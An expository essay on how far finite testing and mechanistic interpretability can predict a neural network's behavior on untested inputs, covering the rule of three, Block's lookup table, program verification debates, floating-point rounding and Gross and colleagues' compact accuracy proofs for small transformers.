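# Predicting a neural network's behavior on untested inputs from its mechanism

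## What finite tests leave open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a program changes the weights step by step until the network's outputs fit a collection of examples. The trained network may translate sentences or label photographs, but nobody wrote down the procedure it uses. Developers learn how it behaves by running it on test inputs and examining the outputs. They can run only a finite number of tests, but the network will also produce an output for every input they didn't test.

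Researchers can predict a network's behavior on untested inputs in two ways. They can treat the tested inputs as a sample and infer that the network behaves similarly on the rest. Or they can work out the algorithm that the network's weights implement and deduce what that algorithm does on the untested inputs. How much the second method could add depends on how much sampling can already establish.

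### What a clean run of tests establishes

Suppose a network fails on an unknown fraction p of inputs, and a tester draws n inputs independently at random and sees no failures. The probability of this result is (1 − p)^n. At 95% confidence, the tester can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives the upper limit p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n). When p is small, this limit is roughly 3/n, because ln(0.05) ≈ −3 and ln(1 − p) ≈ −p.

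Statisticians call this the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand published it in 1983 for medical data, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons who report a series of operations without a complication. After 10,000 tests without a failure, the rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 10,000. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists exact counts of failure-free trials: 29 for a rate below 10%, 299 for a rate below 1% and 2,995 for a rate below 0.1%.

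The 95% describes the test procedure, which would produce at least one failure in more than 95% of runs if the true failure rate were above the limit. Rates below the limit, including zero, remain possible, and a model with a nonzero rate in that range can easily pass. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model with one harmful output per 10,000 prompts has a 36.8% chance of producing none in 10,000 independent tests.

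Test sets often violate the independence condition. Their makers tend to write many prompts from a few templates, and a network that handles one prompt in such a family will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics, which divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the average family size and ρ is the correlation within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so ten thousand tests carry about as much information as 2,900 independent ones. The correction is only approximate.

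Better sampling can fix dependence between tests, but it cannot help when inputs in real use follow a different input distribution, meaning a different rule for how likely each input is. In Kaur's argument, all the failures lie in one region of inputs that the test distribution almost never reaches and the distribution in real use almost always does. The network passes its tests, then fails nearly every time in use. Without some assumption that links the two distributions, passing tests under one puts no limit on the failure rate under the other.

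*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car tested mostly in dry weather and sold to someone in a snowy region. If snow makes up a fraction ε of the test distribution, the probability that m tests include no snow is (1 − ε)^m. With snow in one test scene per 100,000, this probability is about 90% for ten thousand tests. If two driving networks have identical outputs except in snow, where only one is safe, no analysis of snow-free test results can tell them apart. Srivastava uses this to show that any method that estimates risk from test outputs alone has a worst-case expected error of at least (δL/4)(1 − ε)^m, where δ is the share of snow in real use and L is the difference in average loss between snow and other conditions. If the owner drives only in snow, and the unsafe network always fails there and never elsewhere, the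 lower bound after those ten thousand tests is about 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A tester who suspects that snow causes failures can test in snow, but no way of choosing tests works in general for finding failures under conditions that nobody suspected. Srivastava constructs networks in which a hash function, a rule that scatters inputs as if at random, determines which inputs the network fails on. Every query then has the same small chance ε of hitting such an input, however the tester chose it. Real networks may not behave this way, but a tester who sees only their outputs cannot rule it out.

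Test prompts can differ substantially from the inputs a model receives in real use. Kaur compared two widely used collections of harmful test prompts with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. On a measure of text similarity, prompts from the collections scored 0.18 to 0.19 against each other and less than 0.06 against the users' queries. The comparison covers only ordinary use, so the collections may still resemble the deliberate attacks their makers had in mind.

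### How quickly the inputs multiply

When a claim's domain, the set of inputs it covers, is small enough, a tester can check the claim by brute force, running the network on every input instead of relying on statistics. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies tiny networks that pick out the largest of four whole numbers, each between 0 and 63. There are 64^4 possible inputs, about 16.8 million. Gross said in an AXRP interview, *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), that checking them all takes a minute or a minute and a half.

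Each additional position multiplies the work by 64. Twenty positions allow 64^20 inputs, about 1.3 × 10^36, and checking them all at the same speed would take more than 10^23 years. Language models have far larger vocabularies and take far longer inputs.

The 3/n rule limits the failure rate regardless of the size of the domain, but the number of failures this limit permits grows with the domain. Ten thousand tests without a failure, drawn uniformly at random from all the sequences, give a limit of 3 in 10,000 for both four positions and twenty. That permits about 5,000 failures among the 16.8 million sequences of four positions, and about 4 × 10^32 among the 1.3 × 10^36 sequences of twenty.

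The set of realistic inputs is smaller than the set of all possible inputs, but it too has a great many dimensions. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) illustrates this with photographs, since an arbitrary object might enter the frame of any natural image from any side. The interpretability researcher Chris Olah once favored the view that most possible inputs are junk and only realistic ones matter, but he came to doubt it.

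### Four claims about good behavior

"It will behave well" can mean at least four different things, and evidence for one of them may be worth little for another.

The most familiar kind of claim about a network is that its average accuracy over a stated input distribution is at least some value. Gross and colleagues write such claims as E[f(l, M(t))] ≥ b, where t is an input drawn from the distribution, l is the correct answer, M(t) is the network's output, f scores how well M(t) agrees with l, and b is the lower bound on the average score. Random testing is well suited to these claims, but it is easy to read too much into them. The 151 networks that Gross and colleagues trained on the largest-of-four task had an average accuracy of 99.92% over the whole domain, and a network with exactly that accuracy is wrong on about 13,000 of the 16.8 million sequences.

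Correctness on every input in a domain is a much stronger claim. It is a worst-case claim, so a single failure makes it false, whereas an average-case claim tolerates failures that are rare under the chosen distribution. Random tests can refute a worst-case claim but cannot establish it unless they cover every input in the domain. The stronger claim is attractive because it does not depend on the distribution. A network that is right on every input in the domain stays right however the frequencies of those inputs shift, so the difficulty with the snowy region disappears as long as the domain included snow.

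Developers of widely used systems often care about the probability of a rare failure. A language model may give safe answers throughout a small trial and still reveal dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem and proposes a way to forecast such failures from fewer queries. By the rule of three, 10,000 tests without a failure cannot exclude a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 failures in a billion requests. Lowering that limit to one in a million by testing alone takes about three million tests without a failure.

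Formally this is still a claim about an average, with a score that counts only the failures of interest, but the practical difference is large. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, suggested to Gross that overall accuracy is the wrong measure when the worry is a small chance of something very bad. Gross replied that proofs like those in the 2024 paper divide the inputs into cases, bound the worst result within each case, and then combine the cases by weight. One can therefore put more weight on the dangerous cases, or require that no bad input exist, without changing the method, though the bounds might be much worse.

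Last, someone may want to know the output on one particular new input. Running the network is usually the easiest way to find out, but prediction is worth the effort when the input does not exist yet or when a wrong output would cause immediate harm. A limit on the failure rate helps little in these cases, because it does not identify which inputs fail, and the new input may be one of them.

### Block's lookup table

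A machine may behave perfectly on every input a test could cover, yet work in a way that gives no reason to expect the same on other inputs. The philosopher Ned Block described such a machine in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). It takes the Turing test, in which a judge converses by teletype with a hidden partner for, say, an hour and tries to tell whether the partner is a person or a machine.

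Only finitely many conversations fit into an hour of typing. Block imagines a large team of programmers who record on tape every such conversation in which one party's contributions are all sensible, and a machine that uses the tape to converse with a judge. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. When the judge answers with C, the machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B, C, and so on. If the programmers made no mistakes, the machine responds sensibly to whatever the judge types, for the full hour.

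Block says the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because all the wit in its replies belongs to its programmers. Block concludes that the capacity to respond sensibly is not sufficient for intelligence, and that whether behavior counts as intelligent depends in part on the internal processing behind it, a doctrine Block calls psychologism. Ben-Yami disputes the argument in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, maintaining that the machine's linguistic behavior, not the nature of its inner processes, shows that it lacks intelligence.

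The machine illustrates a problem for prediction whether or not it is intelligent. Each of its replies is sensible because a programmer put that reply on the tape. Nothing in the search procedure connects one entry with another, so an observer who knows the procedure and has seen a thousand good replies still can't use it to tell whether the next entry is good. The observer can apply the 3/n rule to randomly chosen conversations, but that relies on sampling rather than on knowledge of the mechanism. The tape also covers only an hour, so the machine has no entry for the sixty-first minute, although a person who had talked sensibly for sixty minutes would very likely manage another.

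Block considers the objection that such a machine could never exist, since by a rough estimate an hour's conversation allows 10^1500 strings, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block answers that logical possibility is enough for a thesis about the concept of intelligence. The objection has more force for predicting real networks. No physical system that copes with a broad sample of conversations can be storing every possible conversation, so it must use a more compact method, but that method need not be general. Block suggests a hybrid that combines a modest store of recorded conversations with a "bag of tricks" like that of Joseph Weizenbaum's early chat program, which picked out keywords and returned stock phrases. A trained network could in principle be such a mixture, right for general reasons on some inputs and by rote or luck on others, and test scores alone do not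 distinguish these cases.

### Reading an algorithm from the weights

In a neural network, one can look for the difference in the weights. A typical network consists of layers of simple units that take numbers from the previous layer. A unit multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products, usually adds a constant, and applies a fixed function to the total. One common choice is the ReLU function, max(0, x), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If a ReLU unit has weights 1 and −2 and no added constant, the inputs 3 and 2 give a sum of −1 and an output of 0, while the inputs 3 and 1 give a sum of 1 and an output of 1.

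A unit that outputs zero whenever its sum is negative shows how tests can miss part of a network. If the sum is negative in every test, the weights leading out of the unit have no effect, and the results would be the same whatever those weights were. The weights take effect when a new input pushes the sum above zero. Someone who reads the weights can see them without finding such an input.

Language networks are usually transformers, which add a component called attention. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a typical attention mechanism as a weighted sum over a set of inputs, where another part of the network computes each input's weight. Attention thus controls how much each position in a text contributes to the computation at another, and these amounts change with the text. Finally, the network computes a score, called a logit, for each possible output and predicts the output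 with the largest logit. In the task with four numbers, there are 64 logits, one for each possible answer.

Reverse-engineering a network means working back from its weights, and from the numbers that pass through its layers when it runs, to a description of the algorithm it carries out, called a mechanistic explanation. Olah compares this to analyzing a compiled, machine-readable computer program without its human-readable source code. The weights correspond to the compiled program, and the numbers inside a running network correspond to the computer's memory. Olah remarks in the talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability* that a neural network never had source code, because training turns an objective directly into weights.

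The comparison with programs matters for untested inputs because programmers can understand a program without running it on every input. They read its code, which is finite and far shorter than a list of its inputs and outputs. A network's weights are also a finite description of what it does on its whole domain, "if we can somehow understand them", as Olah adds. Understanding them is hard. The largest language models had hundreds of billions of weights when Olah wrote this in 2022. An analyst also has to decide which numbers inside the network belong together as one variable and what that variable represents, which is difficult because many single units respond to several unrelated things. Olah expects the task to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large and complicated program.

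Researchers have described the mechanisms of some very small networks in terms that also apply to untested inputs. Gross and colleagues found that their networks pick the largest of four numbers by giving larger numbers exponentially more attention and copying the attended numbers into the logits. That description fits in one sentence and covers sequences nobody has run. A full description of Block's machine, which looks up its replies on a tape, would have to list every entry on the tape.

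## How knowledge of a mechanism supports a claim about untested inputs

Predicting a network's answers on untested inputs requires a description of its algorithm and separate evidence for three claims. The algorithm must give the right answers, the network must follow it closely enough, and the computer that runs the network must do the arithmetic as expected.

### The argument in four premises

Suppose a network picks the answer with the highest score. A mechanistic explanation describes the algorithm behind the scores. Researchers can often turn this description into an idealized model, a simplified network that follows the explanation exactly. The running system then answers correctly on every input in a domain if four premises hold:

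1. The algorithm gives the correct answer on every input in the domain.
2. On every input in the domain, each of the network's scores stays within some error ε of the algorithm's score.
3. The algorithm's lead, meaning its score for the correct answer minus its highest score for a wrong one, is always larger than such errors can remove.
4. The running system computes what the weights specify.

If each of the network's scores can differ from the algorithm's by up to ε, the correct answer's score could be ε too low and a wrong answer's ε too high. The algorithm must therefore score the correct answer more than 2ε above every wrong answer to guarantee that the network ranks it first. For example, if the algorithm gives the correct answer 10 and the best wrong answer 7, errors of up to 1 leave the correct answer with at least 9 and the wrong answer with at most 8, but errors of up to 2 could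 reverse their order. If the premises hold on only part of the domain, the network's accuracy is still at least that part's share of the input distribution.

Premise 1 is about the algorithm alone, so a mathematician can prove it without running the network. The proof would require reading the whole tape of Block's conversation machine, but for a compact algorithm it may take a few lines. In their largest-of-four networks, Gross and colleagues found that a number gets, on average, about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. The hardest sequences for such an algorithm contain one largest number and three copies of the number just below. The largest then receives about 53% of the attention, so the algorithm gives the right answer. But an algorithm that is correct on one domain can be wrong on a larger one. With the same ratio and twenty positions, nineteen copies of the number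 just below would leave the largest only 15% of the attention, and the algorithm would give the wrong answer.

The lead in premise 3 also varies from input to input. In these networks, copying raises a number's own score by about 21.7 relative to the others, so a 53–47 split of attention gives a lead of only about 1.5. If the three rivals are two below the largest number instead of one, the lead grows to about 13. The networks also have a path that bypasses attention and changes the scores by about 2.5 on average. This path makes almost no difference to overall accuracy, but it could change the answer on the hardest sequences. These figures are rough because they combine averages over many networks and entries.

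Premise 2 concerns faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the network computes. It is usually the hardest of the four premises to establish, because it covers every input in the domain and every part of the network, including the parts the explanation leaves out. Premise 4 is about chips and software, so it needs evidence from outside the weights.

### A network with one exception

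A very small network shows how the argument works. It takes a whole number x from 0 to 1,000 and computes

y = x + 100·ReLU(x − 999).

Up to 999, the ReLU unit outputs zero and the network copies its input. At 1,000 the unit outputs 1, and y is 1,100.

A tester who tries 100 different inputs at random has about a 10% chance (100 in 1,001) of including 1,000. The other 90% of the time, every test fits the explanation "the network copies its input", and the rule of three puts the share of exceptions below about 3%, which allows some 30 of them anywhere in the domain. The weights show that 1,000 is the only exception, because the unit switches on only when x exceeds 999 and the domain contains one such number. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, describes the same difficulty with testing ordinary software. An experienced driver can judge from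 a short drive how a car will handle a steep hill, but software can resemble a car that drives beautifully and explodes when exactly 26 leaves blow underneath it.

Even the incorrect explanation can support a correct prediction. Suppose the output controls an alarm that sounds above 1,200. If the network only copied its input, its output would never exceed 1,000. The weights show that the unexplained remainder, the part of the computation the explanation leaves out, adds at most 100 anywhere in the domain. The output therefore never exceeds 1,100, and the alarm stays silent on every input, although the explanation is wrong at 1,000. If the alarm sounds above 1,050 instead, the argument fails because the remainder can add more than the gap of 50, and the alarm does sound at an input of 1,000.

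The limit of 100 holds only within the domain. At an input of 2,000 the remainder would be 100,100.

This network's weights are easy to read because it has a single ReLU unit, which takes x directly as its input. In a larger network, most units respond to combinations of other units' outputs, and finding which network inputs activate a given unit can itself be a hard problem.

### When the explanation itself rests on samples

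Researchers usually find a mechanistic explanation by running the network on some inputs and watching what happens inside, then check it by running the network on more inputs. If premise 2 rests on such checks, the argument seems to depend again on the inference from samples that it was meant to replace. If a network and its idealized model agree on all n random inputs tested, the rule of three still permits a disagreement rate of up to about 3/n. The explanation might also hold only on familiar inputs, and random tests on those inputs would not reveal this.

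Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, treat mechanistic explanations as scientific hypotheses, which observations can refute but never prove. They distinguish an explanation's accuracy, the probability it gives to the data already seen, from its fruitfulness, the probability it gives to data that was unavailable when the explanation was made. They mention a case in which two research teams analyzed the same model and found incompatible mechanisms that both appeared valid.

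They also list simplicity among the properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. On this view, a simple explanation that passes many tests deserves more confidence than the rule of three alone would justify. This seems right as a general guide, and scientists rely on it constantly, but simplicity sets no limit on the exceptions. "The network copies its input" is simpler than the true description of the example network, but it is wrong on one of the network's 1,001 inputs.

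A better reply is that premise 2 compares two mathematical functions, and both are available in full. A mathematician may guess a formula from its first few cases and then prove it for all of them, and starting from examples doesn't weaken the proof. Similarly, once researchers have an explanation, they can try to deduce from the weights how far the network departs from it on any input in the domain.

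Gross and colleagues first prove that a certain computation, applied to the weights of any network with the same architecture, never returns a number higher than that network's true accuracy. They then run it on a particular network's weights. They use the explanation to choose the computation, but they don't have to assume the explanation is right. Where it leaves something out, they assume the most harmful values their method allows, which gives a worst-case bound. A poor explanation will give a low bound, perhaps even a vacuous one such as "accuracy is at least 0%", but the bound will still be true if the proof and the calculation contain no mistakes.

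This reply requires access to the weights and an explanation precise enough to calculate with. A sentence about what a part of the network does is usually not that precise. The reply also tends to be either slow to compute or loose in what it guarantees. Brute force takes about 2^47 arithmetic operations for each of the largest-of-four networks and gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. One proof that uses some knowledge of the mechanism takes about 2^25 operations, roughly four million times fewer, but guarantees only 95.3% on average. Proofs that take even fewer operations guarantee less. These networks are also very small. Gross and colleagues point out that programmers have formally verified very few large software projects, and none of them compares with a large transformer.

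### Steel on rats, mice and people

Biologists and economists also use mechanisms to reach conclusions about cases they cannot test. One of the main examples in the philosopher Daniel Steel's *Across the Boundaries* (2008) is whether a substance that causes cancer in rats also causes it in people. The simplest policy, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a causal relationship carries over unless there is a reason to think otherwise. Trott points out in *Escaping the extrapolator's circle* that this policy, oddly, lets people extrapolate more freely when they know less about the two populations, because they are aware of fewer differences.

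To extrapolate better from rats to people, researchers need evidence that the relevant mechanisms are similar in both. But if they already knew the mechanism in people well enough to confirm this, they would not need to study the rats. Steel calls this problem the extrapolator's circle.

Steel's solution is to compare only the stages of the process where important differences are likely to arise or show up. Aflatoxins, poisons made by certain molds, cause cancer in rats, but studies found no such effect in mice. Testing this directly on people would be unethical, so researchers compared how the three species process the poison. The first phase of metabolism was similar in all three. In the second phase, mice neutralized the poison very effectively, while rats and people did not. Human cells in the laboratory also showed the same kind of mutation as cells in living rats. Steel concludes that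 rats are a better model for people than mice are. For another part of the evidence, the amount of poison bound to DNA, Trott notes that a skeptic might also want a comparison with laboratory-grown rat cells.

The problem changes when both cases are inputs to one network. Rats and people are different organisms, and researchers run into the circle because they have limited access to one of them. Tested and untested inputs go through the same weights, so anyone who has the weights has the full mechanism for both, although different parts may be active. A researcher who recorded only the internal activity of the example network on inputs up to 999 would see a ReLU unit that always outputs zero. The researcher would have to run the network at 1,000 to learn from such recordings whether the unit stays at zero there, so the circle remains. The weights avoid the circle because they give the condition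 that turns the unit on. Steel's advice to concentrate on stages where important differences are likely still applies, and in a network of ReLU units it suggests looking closely at what switches each unit on.

Steel also discusses interventions that change the mechanism itself. In one Malaysian village, an irrigation project allowed farmers to grow two rice crops a year. At first everyone benefited. Then landowners found it better to rent harvesting machines than to hire laborers, and wages fell. A generalization that was accurate before the project could therefore mislead people about the project's effects. Further training similarly changes a network's weights, so researchers need to retest an explanation that they checked against the old weights.

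### What a program proof covers

Computer scientists have argued since the 1970s about what a proof can establish about a program. C. A. R. Hoare, a founder of program verification, wrote in 1969 that one can in principle deduce from a program's text all the consequences of executing it "in any given environment". Critics later quoted the sentence without that qualification, as the mathematician Richard Dudley complained. Premise 4 covers the environment.

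*Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (De Millo, Lipton and Perlis, 1979), the first well-known attack on program verification, argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem because others read its proof, restate it and use it. Even then errors can survive for years, as when Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-color conjecture stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the flaw. The paper argued that nobody would read a program verification with such care. It gave the example of a programmer who submits a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and gets back a 20,000-line proof with the message "VERIFIED". The programmer would know that the program met its specification, but not how safe it was or what would happen outside the limits within which it worked.

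They also predicted that for a real program of any size, the message would never come. That prediction has failed. According to Paulson, seL4, the central part of an operating system, is fully verified. Leslie Lamport replied to them the same year in a *Letter to the Editor*, saying that they had made excellent observations but drawn some wrong conclusions. He thought they had offered a false choice between an engineering approach that ignores verification and an unrealistic form of verification that only its most naive supporters wanted. People also don't need to read every line of a long proof when a computer can check it. The proofs by Gross and colleagues combine a general argument that people can read with a long calculation left to a machine.

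Another of the 1979 objections is harder to answer, and it affects premise 1. Someone has to turn an informal idea of what a program should do into a formal specification, and no proof can show that this translation is right. The translation is trivial for picking the largest of four numbers. But a claim that a language model "never gives dangerous advice" needs a definition of dangerous advice that applies to every text in the domain, and even a perfect proof would be of little use if the definition were poor. De Millo and colleagues also doubted that success with small algorithms would carry over to large systems, whose specifications can be nearly as long as the programs. They cited the payroll of the French national railroad, which had more than 3,000 pay rates.

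The philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* (1988) that completely reliable verification of program performance is not even theoretically possible. He reasoned that people can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is part of a causal process, and no proof can guarantee what a causal process will do. Ten verification researchers replied in an angry letter, printed in 1989 under the heading *Editorial Process Verification*. They accused Fetzer of attacking a "straw man", since their field didn't claim to give an absolute guarantee about hardware. Fetzer answered that Tony Hoare and Edsger Dijkstra had made such claims. He distinguished absolute verification, which is conclusive but doesn't apply to physical systems, from relative verification, which applies to physical systems but isn't conclusive.

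The logician Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*, attributed much of the quarrel to confusing a mathematical model with the thing it represents. Theorems about programs are theorems about a model of the computer. They apply to the real computer to the extent that the model fits it, just as theorems in physics apply to real planets. Engineers usually know how they built a computer, so they have better grounds for trusting their model than most scientists have for trusting theirs. Paulson accepts Fetzer's argument only against someone who thinks that verification makes testing unnecessary. The developers of the seL4 kernel still test code that the proof assumes is correct, configurations that it doesn't cover, and the kernel's timing. The bugs that researchers found in CompCert, a largely verified program that translates C code into machine instructions, were in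 its unverified parts.

Fetzer's distinction is sound for predictions about neural networks, but it doesn't justify the pessimism that came with it. The fourth premise, unlike the first three, can't be a theorem, so a conclusion that depends on all four is only as certain as the evidence about the machine. That evidence may be very good. Barwise thought the greater danger was in models of the users and the surroundings. Many faults in released programs appear because the designers failed to anticipate some situation or use. For a network, such a failure might mean that people use it on inputs the proof doesn't cover.

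### Which function a machine computes

Premise 4 assumes that there is a fact about which function a machine computes. The philosopher Saul Kripke raised doubts about this in a footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and in a 1984 lecture. His target was functionalism, the view that mental states, like steps in a program, are defined by what they do and not by what they are made of. *Kripke on Functionalism* (Burgess, 2016) sets out the argument from a transcript of the lecture.

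We can't say that a machine multiplies because it gives the product of any two numbers, since no physical machine does. Every machine has finite storage, so some numbers are too long for it, and every machine makes occasional errors and eventually breaks down. The machine's correct outputs also fit functions other than multiplication. One is "nultiplication", which gives the product when the inputs are below some number N, greater than the number of particles in the visible universe, and zero otherwise. Nobody will ever give the machine an input on which the two functions differ.

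Kripke argues that physics does not determine whether a machine is malfunctioning, because to malfunction is to fail to do what one is supposed to do, and physics does not determine what a machine is supposed to do. He therefore rejects the natural answer that the machine would give the product every time if it didn't malfunction. The same event may be a malfunction if the machine is meant to run one program and normal operation if it is meant to run another. For an ordinary computer, the designers' intentions determine which program it is meant to run. An object that fell from the sky would have no designers, and Kripke thinks the brain has none either, or at least none who have revealed their intentions to us.

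Edward Stabler argued in *Kripke on functionalism and automata* (1987) that the usual definition of physical computation is not circular and withstands Kripke's criticism. Others consider the question open. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* extends the argument from minds to computers and warns that, unless someone answers it, we may never have a good understanding of what computers are.

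A trained network falls between Kripke's two cases. Engineers choose the chips and the rules of arithmetic and intend the system to apply those rules to the stored weights, so a wrong sum counts as a malfunction. But nobody chose the algorithm, which training produced. If the example network had learned its weights, its output of 1,100 would be an incorrect copy but the correct result of applying its weights. The argument from the four premises limits the difference, over a stated domain, between the function given by the weights and the function people want, so it doesn't require anyone to decide which function the network "really" computes.

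### Rounding, hardware and serving software

The function that a network's weights specify depends on the arithmetic used to compute it. Proofs about networks often use exact real-number arithmetic, but computers usually store numbers in floating-point form, with a limited number of digits, and round the result of each operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), a paper on the gap between verified and deployed networks, gives an example. In single precision, a common 32-bit format, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 comes out as 0, because the format can't store the last digit of 2^24 + 1. In double precision the result is 1. The order of operations also matters. With a particular rounding rule, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0 even in double precision, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

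Rounding can change the example network's behavior. Formats with fewer digits make larger rounding errors, as *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) confirms for two 16-bit formats. One of these, bfloat16, keeps only eight significant binary digits, so between 512 and 1,024 it represents only multiples of four and rounds 999 to 1,000. If a computer stores every number in the example in bfloat16, the ReLU unit's threshold moves to 1,000, the unit never switches on, and the exception at 1,000 disappears. The computer also rounds the inputs, so 999 comes out as 1,000 and 997 as 996. The output differs from x on 494 of the 1,001 inputs. A proof that assumes real-number arithmetic would therefore be wrong about this system, even though it is correct about the formula.

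A large language model can compute slightly different numbers for the same request on different occasions. *LLM-42* (2026) attributes this to batching, a common way to save time in which the serving software processes several users' requests together. The chip divides up its additions differently depending on the size of the batch, so other people's requests can change the order in which it adds the numbers for yours. According to *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), the differences are usually a few units in the last stored digit, and the highest-scoring candidate for the next word usually stays the same. But if two candidates are almost tied, a tiny difference can swap them, and the rest of the text may then differ too.

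Researchers can account for rounding by adding the largest possible rounding error to ε. Errors of the usual size would not change a prediction with a large lead, but they could change a near-tie. Errors can also be larger than usual, and *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) presents a way to construct images that exploit them. It warns that a verifier gives no safety guarantee against malicious inputs unless it models floating-point arithmetic correctly or conservatively. The verifier rounds its own numbers too, so its errors also count. Researchers can model the exact arithmetic of both the network and the verifier, or use quantized networks, whose coarser numbers avoid floating-point calculation. Gross and colleagues handle the difference between real and floating-point numbers in a separate part of their proofs.

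The rest of the system can make a prediction wrong even when the arithmetic is right. Software has to load the correct weights, convert the user's text into the network's input and choose an answer from the scores. If the software picks an answer at random, favoring higher scores, it can give a wrong answer even when there is a proof that the correct one always scores highest. Chips can also overheat or fail.

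Engineers can check for most of these problems by running the system and comparing its results with a slower, more careful calculation. This is still sampling, but it draws on much more experience than tests of a single network do, because other programs use the same chips and arithmetic software all the time. People would have many chances to notice a fault that affected all those programs, although running them wouldn't show what one particular network does at 1,000.

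## Turning a reverse-engineered algorithm into a proven accuracy bound

In a 2024 NeurIPS paper, Gross and colleagues used the weights of networks that pick the largest of four numbers to prove a bound on the networks' accuracy. They chose the simplest setting they could to find out whether formal reasoning about a network could ever take less computation than running it on every input.

### The task and the networks

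The researchers used sequences of four numbers from 0 to 63 because four was the longest length for which checking every sequence was practical. They could therefore compare every proven bound with the exact accuracy.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks that differed only in their random seeds. Each network trained on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible. Their accuracy over all possible sequences averaged 0.9992, with a standard deviation of 0.0015. Nearly all the sequences a network got right were therefore absent from its training data.

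Each network is a one-layer transformer with one attention head, no ReLU units and 8,320 learned values in total. It represents each of the 64 possible numbers and each of the four positions by a list of 32 learned values, and adds each number's list to the list for its position. The attention head then gives every position a score that depends on the number there and on the last number in the sequence. Softmax turns the four scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. These weights set how much each position contributes to the 64 logits. The last number also contributes to the logits through a path that bypasses attention.

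Softmax is the only step in this network that goes beyond multiplying and adding. Researchers can therefore multiply the weight matrices together in advance and describe almost everything in three tables, each with 64 rows and 64 columns. Call them A, C and D. A(q, t) is the attention score of the number t when the last number is q. C(t, j) is what t would add to the logit for answer j if it received all the attention. D(q, j) is what the last number adds directly. For the sequence t₁, t₂, t₃, t₄, the logit for answer j is

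w₁C(t₁, j) + w₂C(t₂, j) + w₃C(t₃, j) + w₄C(t₄, j) + D(t₄, j),

where w₁ to w₄ are the attention weights that softmax computes from the scores in A. Two much smaller tables add corrections that depend on position.

### Larger numbers get more attention

Gross and colleagues studied one network closely and then checked that the same statistics held in all 151 networks. In table A, the last number has almost no effect on the score, which rises by an average of 1.236 for each unit increase in the number receiving attention. This produces the ratio of 3.4 between neighboring numbers, since e^1.236 is about 3.44.

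Table C has large values on its diagonal, so attention to 40 mainly raises the logit for 40. This copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but this rarely matters because only 2,401 sequences (about one in 7,000) consist entirely of numbers below 7. The corrections for position are tiny. When the researchers removed the effect of position on attention, the average accuracy went from 0.9992 to 0.9993.

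Suppose that the largest number appears once and the other three are all g below it. If the score rises by exactly 1.236 per unit, the largest number's share of the attention is

1 / (1 + 3e^(−1.236g)).

For g = 1, this gives the 53% from the earlier example. The share rises to 80% for g = 2, 93% for g = 3 and 98% for g = 4.

The formula is an idealization that relies on averages and ignores position, and none of the proofs depends on it. The hardest sequences for the algorithm contain three copies of the number just below their largest, and there are only 252 of them among the 16.8 million. About 6% of all sequences contain the number just below their largest at least once.

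### A calculation and an argument

Each proof pairs a computer program with a mathematical argument. If C(M) is the number that the program calculates from the weights of a network M, the argument establishes that

C(M) ≤ accuracy of M, for every M with this architecture.

The record of running the program on one network completes the proof for that network. The same argument applies to all 151 networks because it doesn't depend on their particular weights. Gross told AXRP that the team wrote the programs in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and the arguments with pen and paper. The team could have used a proof assistant, software that checks mathematical reasoning, for both.

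The researchers measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program performs, because the written argument is tiny by comparison. They don't count the time spent studying the network and inventing the proof, so a compact proof is quick to check but may have taken a very long time to find.

Two proofs require no understanding of the network. The first uses a program that always returns zero, which is a valid lower bound on any network's accuracy and takes almost no computation, but is vacuous. The second uses brute force, running the network on every input and counting the correct answers. This gives the accuracy by definition, so the argument for its validity takes only one line, but the program takes about 2^47 operations.

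Gross told AXRP that one can move between these extremes without learning anything about the network, by running it on some of the inputs, counting the correct answers and treating all other inputs as failures. The bound can then grow only in proportion to the computation. By the paper's estimates, 2^25 operations would be enough to run about four sequences, which would prove an accuracy of at least 0.00002%. With the same number of operations, the cubic proof establishes a bound of 95.3% on average.

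### Proving many sequences at once

Gross first chooses a compute budget, then looks for a way to divide the inputs into few enough cases to fit it. The cubic proof is named for its budget, which grows with the cube of the number of possible values (here, 64³).

The cases depend on the largest number, the last number, and how many of the first three positions hold a number smaller than the largest. In one case, the largest number is 50, the last is 30, and two of the first three positions hold numbers smaller than 50, x and y. Each of x and y has 50 possible values, and there are three ways to place them, which makes 7,500 sequences. Gross and colleagues prove that it is enough to check the sequences in which x and y are equal.

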